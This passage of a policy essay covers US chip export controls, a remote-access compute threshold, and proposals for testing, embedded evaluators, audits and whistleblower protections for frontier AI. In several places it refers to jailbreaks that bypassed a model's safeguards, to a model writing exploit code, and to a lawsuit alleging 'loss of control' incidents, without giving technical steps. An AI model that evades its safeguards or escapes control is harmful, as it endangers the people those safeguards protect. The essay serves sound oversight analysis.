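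Officials began to act on the claims before anyone outside had verified them. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklisting. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that BIS had opened a formal investigation into the chips, while talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List, Commerce's list of restricted buyers, were preliminary. BIS can investigate the chips with shipping records and its own inspectors, but it would need Anthropic's logs to investigate the distillation claim.

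### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Chipmakers also have private evidence about China, mostly from their sales, and they tend to argue for looser controls. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a slower chip that it could sell in China without a licence under the 2023 rules. On 9 April 2025, BIS told the company in an is-informed letter that it now needed a licence. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and its report to investors is the only public record of the letter, according to the National Law Review. In that report, Nvidia said the government was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. That concern is about how buyers would use the chips and doesn't depend on any estimate of how good Chinese models were.

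In May Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to about half, and that the controls had spurred on Chinese competitors. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, but its smaller share doesn't show that the alternatives were as good, because Chinese customers had to buy from others once Nvidia couldn't supply them. Huang also had billions of dollars in sales at stake.

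The government reversed its position in July and allowed H20 sales to resume, again without publishing a document. Lutnick said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology, while holding back its best chips, which was close to Huang's argument. Officials had earlier treated Chinese progress as grounds for restricting the H20, but they now used it to justify selling the chip.

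The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's rated performance. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported, citing one person familiar with the discussions, that he decided this after concluding that the Chinese company Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. This claim about foreign availability has the same weakness as those GAO examined for supercomputers, because a comparable product matters much less if its maker can't produce enough of it. In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

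A January 2026 rule put the decision into effect by having BIS consider applications to sell H200-class chips to China case by case, if the exporter met nine conditions. Two of them, according to the National Law Review, are a cap tied to shipments within the United States and a promise by cloud companies not to transfer the weights of models trained on the chips. The second condition shows that officials had considered what buyers would make with the chips, but enforcing it would require tracking the weights inside a Chinese company's network.

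No public document connects CAISI's evaluations with either decision. BIS restricted the H20 and then allowed its export again before CAISI had published any results on DeepSeek, although Commerce had the unpublished tests of R1. Anthropic's distillation figures came out a month after the H200 rule, so they can't have influenced it, but OpenAI had been accusing DeepSeek of distillation since January 2025. Better estimates might not have settled whether to sell the chips. Supporters of H200 sales could cite CAISI's finding that Chinese models were behind as proof that the American lead was safe, and opponents could cite it as proof that the controls were working.

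### Remote access and the 12,000,000 threshold

Chinese companies could use restricted chips without owning them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Data centres there could rent the chips to Chinese customers, which appeared to be legal under BIS's long-standing advice on cloud services.

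Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to the National Law Review (2026), the requirement can also apply to chips already in a foreign data centre if the owner starts using them this way.

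Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units for each H100

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with about 760 H100s before the requirement applies. For the newer B200, which has a rating of about 36,000, the limit is about 333 chips.

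A cluster of 760 H100s is very small by the standards of frontier AI. It would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in the old reporting rule, if each chip ran at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. A cluster threshold this low covers many ordinary commercial uses as well as the training of large models.

The limit applies to combined capacity across "linked data centers" as well as to single sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to work as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of 20 data centres, or 14,000 in total, would have to keep the 20 groups of chips separate to stay under the limit. Separate groups would work for answering customers' questions but not for training one large model. Even a small site can be covered, because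 BIS says an older rule already applies to a data centre that provides more than half its computing to a Chinese company.

To apply the threshold, chip suppliers must get information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a customer from another country that is training a model for a Chinese company or supplying one to it. A cloud operator in Malaysia may therefore have to ask a Singaporean startup who owns it and who it is working for.

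These questions are also hard, because companies can hide their owners behind subsidiaries and nominees. But a cloud operator can ask for company records, contracts and bank details, and investigators know how to check them. No official has to estimate how capable a Chinese model is, how many months behind it is or whether its developer distilled Fable. If Moonshot did rent restricted chips in Thailand, BIS could in future act on that alone. Most shipments of these chips to Thailand now also need a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are, as do most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil.

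Estimates of Chinese progress still matter in deciding whether to have such a rule, and agencies disagreed about that decision. The announcement by BIS (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign of a split within the government.

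The rule may eventually provide some evidence about whether a lack of computing power holds Chinese developers back. Data centres that already serve them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. If many developers lose access and CAISI then finds the gap widening, that would suggest the rented chips had mattered. But licensed H200s, smuggled chips, better Chinese chips and generous licensing under the rule could all make the result harder to interpret. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will review applications case by case and has not said what it will consider.

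The customer's nationality is also a crude measure of risk. A Chinese bank that rents 800 H100s in Frankfurt to detect fraud would be over the threshold, while a Canadian company that used the same number to train a hacking model for itself would not be covered. The only exemption based on how the chips are used covers systems that recommend products or content. A Chinese shopping site can therefore rent any number of chips for that purpose, if it rents them for nothing else and someone files the required report with BIS.

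## What would give officials better evidence?

The chip rule relies on records that a cloud operator can demand from its customers. Officials deciding about a model can request less evidence. Government testers had attacked Fable 5 before its release, so access to the model was not officials' main problem in June 2026. When Amazon's report arrived, they had no published comparison with other models, little independent knowledge of how carefully Anthropic worked, and no duty to write down their conclusions. The proposals made since then each address a different part of this problem.

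### Compulsory testing before release

The most direct proposal is the American AI Security Act, which would make the voluntary tests under Executive Order 14409 mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to give the agency information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine the model for chemical, biological and radiological risks as well as hacking. In general, a developer could deploy the model only after following the NSA's recommendations.

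The bill would apply to developers that decline to cooperate, and it would require officials to take a position before a model's launch. A dated recommendation from the NSA would have settled the dispute over whether officials objected to Fable 5's release.

The reviews would take staff. If five developers each released one model a year and substantially modified it three times, the NSA would have 20 reviews a year. At 30 days each, it would have one or two under way on an average day, and more than three if it always used the extension. If it missed a deadline, the developer could deploy anyway. This stops officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an overworked agency might let through models it had barely tested. Even a thorough review can miss things. The testers who attacked Fable 5 before its launch missed Amazon's bypass.

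Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, but other proposals rely on them. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October combines government testing with independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

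Anthropic wants compulsory testing too, but its view of who should be able to stop a model seems to have shifted. In June, according to The Decoder, Amodei called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes an October draft that would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours.

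Amazon's report could hardly have met that standard. The draft would require much better evidence than the June letter did, but a capability test can't prove that harm is imminent. That proof usually comes from intelligence about an attacker. The draft would also bar every other department from suspending a model. It is unclear from published accounts whether Commerce could still avoid the judge by sending an export letter. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

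### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Testing a finished model shows officials little about what the developer did while making it. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and hoped to do this work itself.

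OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the pledge, and both companies have since let evaluators in, on different terms. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms of METR's access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, of which Apollo's is the best documented.

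| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto over findings; METR can publicly question redactions | Own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence shown for them |

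Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*; Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The other assignments support his argument. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot of only six weeks, and Goodfire's work on the inner workings of models is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

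Evaluators who work this closely with a company may come to share its views. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Commercial ties are a more obvious problem. Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, already ran a joint business group with it, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

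The teams are also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

According to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, both companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but hinder the comparisons between companies that export officials most need. METR has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies have at least not applied such a restriction to whole organisations.

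For an export decision, embedded evaluators would help most with checking claims about a company's efforts, such as whether it tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities or whether its monitoring works. They would help less with questions about foreign users. METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, so it couldn't have determined whether a China-linked group had used Mythos. It also can't see the model's architecture, which officials could use to estimate how much hardware a thief would need to run stolen weights.

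### Auditors who report to the board

The external auditors in the White House accord of 29 September would cover more companies, including Meta, which signed the accord but was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Two companies could therefore both receive clean reports after very different checks.

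OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The same work may therefore count towards both the accord and the promise of embedded evaluators.

Because the auditors report to the company's board rather than to officials, Congress could require that CAISI get a copy of each report and that all the auditors use a common set of questions. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The drawback is that people write more cautiously when a regulator will read the result, so a board might get a blunter report, and fix more problems, if the report stayed private.

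### Cleared assessors and a secret threshold

Officials have a good reason to keep the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models secret, since a developer that knew the test could train its model to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also keeps developers from contesting the threshold and outsiders from noticing mistakes in it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch errors.

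The federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres do research for the government, already have secure facilities, and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Their staff could check the secret test without publishing it, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that this would take more time and resources, but considers it manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

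Those contracts are also the plan's weakness, because the centres would be independent of Anthropic but not of the Pentagon, which includes the NSA and has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic for most of the year. An assessor with security clearance and a different sponsor would be more convincing. Officials could also give the threshold to the congressional intelligence committees before testing begins, so that they couldn't change it after seeing whose model was close to it.

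The federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access, based on what an organisation does. This would have helped in June, when Lutnick's second letter relied on a list of names and gave no test for joining it. A foreign hospital or telecommunications company could at least have seen which criteria it didn't meet. But a front company can be set up to meet published criteria, so officials would still need to check who owns each applicant. Neither proposal has been publicly adopted.

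### Protection for people who disclose

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. Under OpenAI's policy, staff may report to government agencies. OpenAI names four as examples, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general, but not BIS or CAISI. California protects certain staff who report catastrophic dangers, but a federal law could protect people at every developer and specify which office can receive a report that contains trade secrets or classified material.

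A law that covered only reports to agencies would leave out conversations with evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and an embedded evaluator learns much less from frightened staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

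AIWI, a group that advises whistleblowers at AI companies, suggests that raising a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But this figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier, because most whistleblowers probably go to their employer first. If 95 per cent did, they would make up about 95 per cent of the cases even if reporting externally were just as risky.

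Legal protection would bring officials some false alarms and reports from people with a grudge. It would also leave the disclosure penalty for companies in place. To reduce that penalty, Congress could give a developer that promptly reports a jailbreak a short period to fix it before Commerce imposes a licence requirement, with an exception for attacks already under way. A company might abuse this by reporting trivial problems to buy time, so the grace period should depend on how complete the report is.

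### Reasons in writing

The easiest proposal to carry out is for officials to write down why they are imposing a control, beforehand or within a fixed number of days afterwards. A useful finding would include the version of the model officials tested, what it did, which other models they compared it with, who they feared would use it, and what would persuade them to lift the control. Intelligence sources and working jailbreaks would go in a classified annex that congressional committees and cleared staff at the company could read.

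Anthropic asked for something close to this when the controls ended, writing that government involvement in AI releases needs "a durable, transparent process" and that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. Reddie wanted to know which risks justify intervention and how much imperfection in safeguards is acceptable. Lutnick answered neither question in his letters, but officials would have to answer both in a written finding.

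Officials may not have time to write findings on the first day of a control, so the duty should allow them to follow soon after. The larger danger is that officials could write boilerplate, copying out the words "unacceptable risk" and putting everything else in the annex. Courts can do little about this while export decisions are exempt from ordinary judicial review, but a law could make a control lapse after, say, 14 days unless the findings had reached Congress. That would stop officials from skipping the findings, though not from writing bad ones.

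### The case for leaving things as they are

Opponents of more government visibility can argue that officials might abuse it. An agency that must approve every release can delay a company it dislikes, or help that company's rival, and cite technical reasons for either decision. Whether or not the administration's feud with Anthropic influenced the June order, a future government could use compulsory reviews that way. Holding information about many unreleased models at once would also make the government an attractive target for spies.

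Longer reviews also delay defenders. Trump put off signing the 90-day draft of the June executive order after objections from industry and from David Sacks, according to an adviser quoted by PPC Land. If a new model finds flaws that older ones miss, another 60 days of review means hospitals and software companies wait 60 days longer to use it to check their own systems. Staged release would soften this trade-off by letting defenders who qualified as trusted partners start after 30 days while officials kept testing until day 90. Small organisations that didn't qualify would still wait the full 90 days.

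Supporters of voluntary access can point to a decent record. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the voluntary order, according to Fortune (2026). The companies have since given evaluators access without a law requiring it, and OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request. Voluntary terms can also improve quickly. According to Reuters, on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published, but by 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some of them. A statute drafted that week might have put the earlier, worse terms into law.

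However, a company has the strongest reason to stop cooperating when the results are bad. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If so, voluntary testing didn't prevent them, though it is unclear how many a compulsory review before release would have caught. The case for requiring companies to provide access and incident reports is stronger than the case for letting officials block releases, because officials can misuse a veto more easily than information.

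### A jailbreak report on a Friday

Suppose a security company emails the Commerce Department about a hosted model at 3 p.m. on a Friday. Its researchers have bypassed the model's safeguards, and the model has found four flaws in a file-transfer program and written code to exploit one of them. This example is invented, but it resembles the events of June closely enough to show how more time would help.

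| Time | What an official could establish | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | Which version the researchers used; whether the flaws are already public; whether the technique works again; whether the developer knows | A request to the developer to keep its logs, block the technique and suspend suspicious accounts |
| Three days | How often other models do the same; whether variations unlock anything worse; whether logs or intelligence show hostile use | If other models match it, the developer's fix is enough. If not, a narrow restriction that expires after 14 days |
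| Two weeks | Whether a second team agrees; what an expert can do with the bypass; whether the fix holds; what a control would cost defenders | Withdrawal, or a longer control with written findings and conditions for lifting it |

In the first hour, an analyst might try the technique ten times and succeed in eight. The exact 95 per cent interval for the true success rate runs from 44 to 97 per cent, so the bypass clearly works. But the analyst still wouldn't know whether it matters. With the figures from the earlier Bayes' rule example, a weekend of tests on weaker models would lower the probability that the ability is unique from 0.41 to about 0.27 if those models often produced the same result, or raise it to 0.82 if they rarely did.

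At 0.82, the developer could apply the narrow restriction by sending all requests of the affected kind to a weaker model, or Commerce could do so by requiring a licence for the few destinations that worry it most. A licence for every foreign person would make sense by Monday only if testers had found a universal jailbreak, or if intelligence showed that a hostile service was already using the bypass.

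Some facts would justify moving faster. If the developer's logs showed on Friday evening that someone was using the exploit against hospitals, the official should ask for the model to go offline at once. The official could only ask, not order, if the attackers were ordinary criminals, because the rule Commerce used in June covers only foreign military intelligence. A spy could also collect a great many answers over a weekend, but a temporary block on the technique deals with much of that risk. Temporary measures can become permanent if officials renew them automatically, so each renewal should require evidence that was not available the first time.

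These measures work only if someone is available to respond to reports. Anthropic promised in June to set up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. CAISI would need its own weekend staff, accounts on the leading models and a tested way to run the same prompts on all of them.

If Commerce had imposed a 72-hour suspension on 12 June instead of an open-ended control, the suspension would have expired on Monday 15 June, the day Anthropic's engineers first met Commerce officials. To renew it, Commerce would first have had to decide whether Fable 5 had done anything that other models couldn't.
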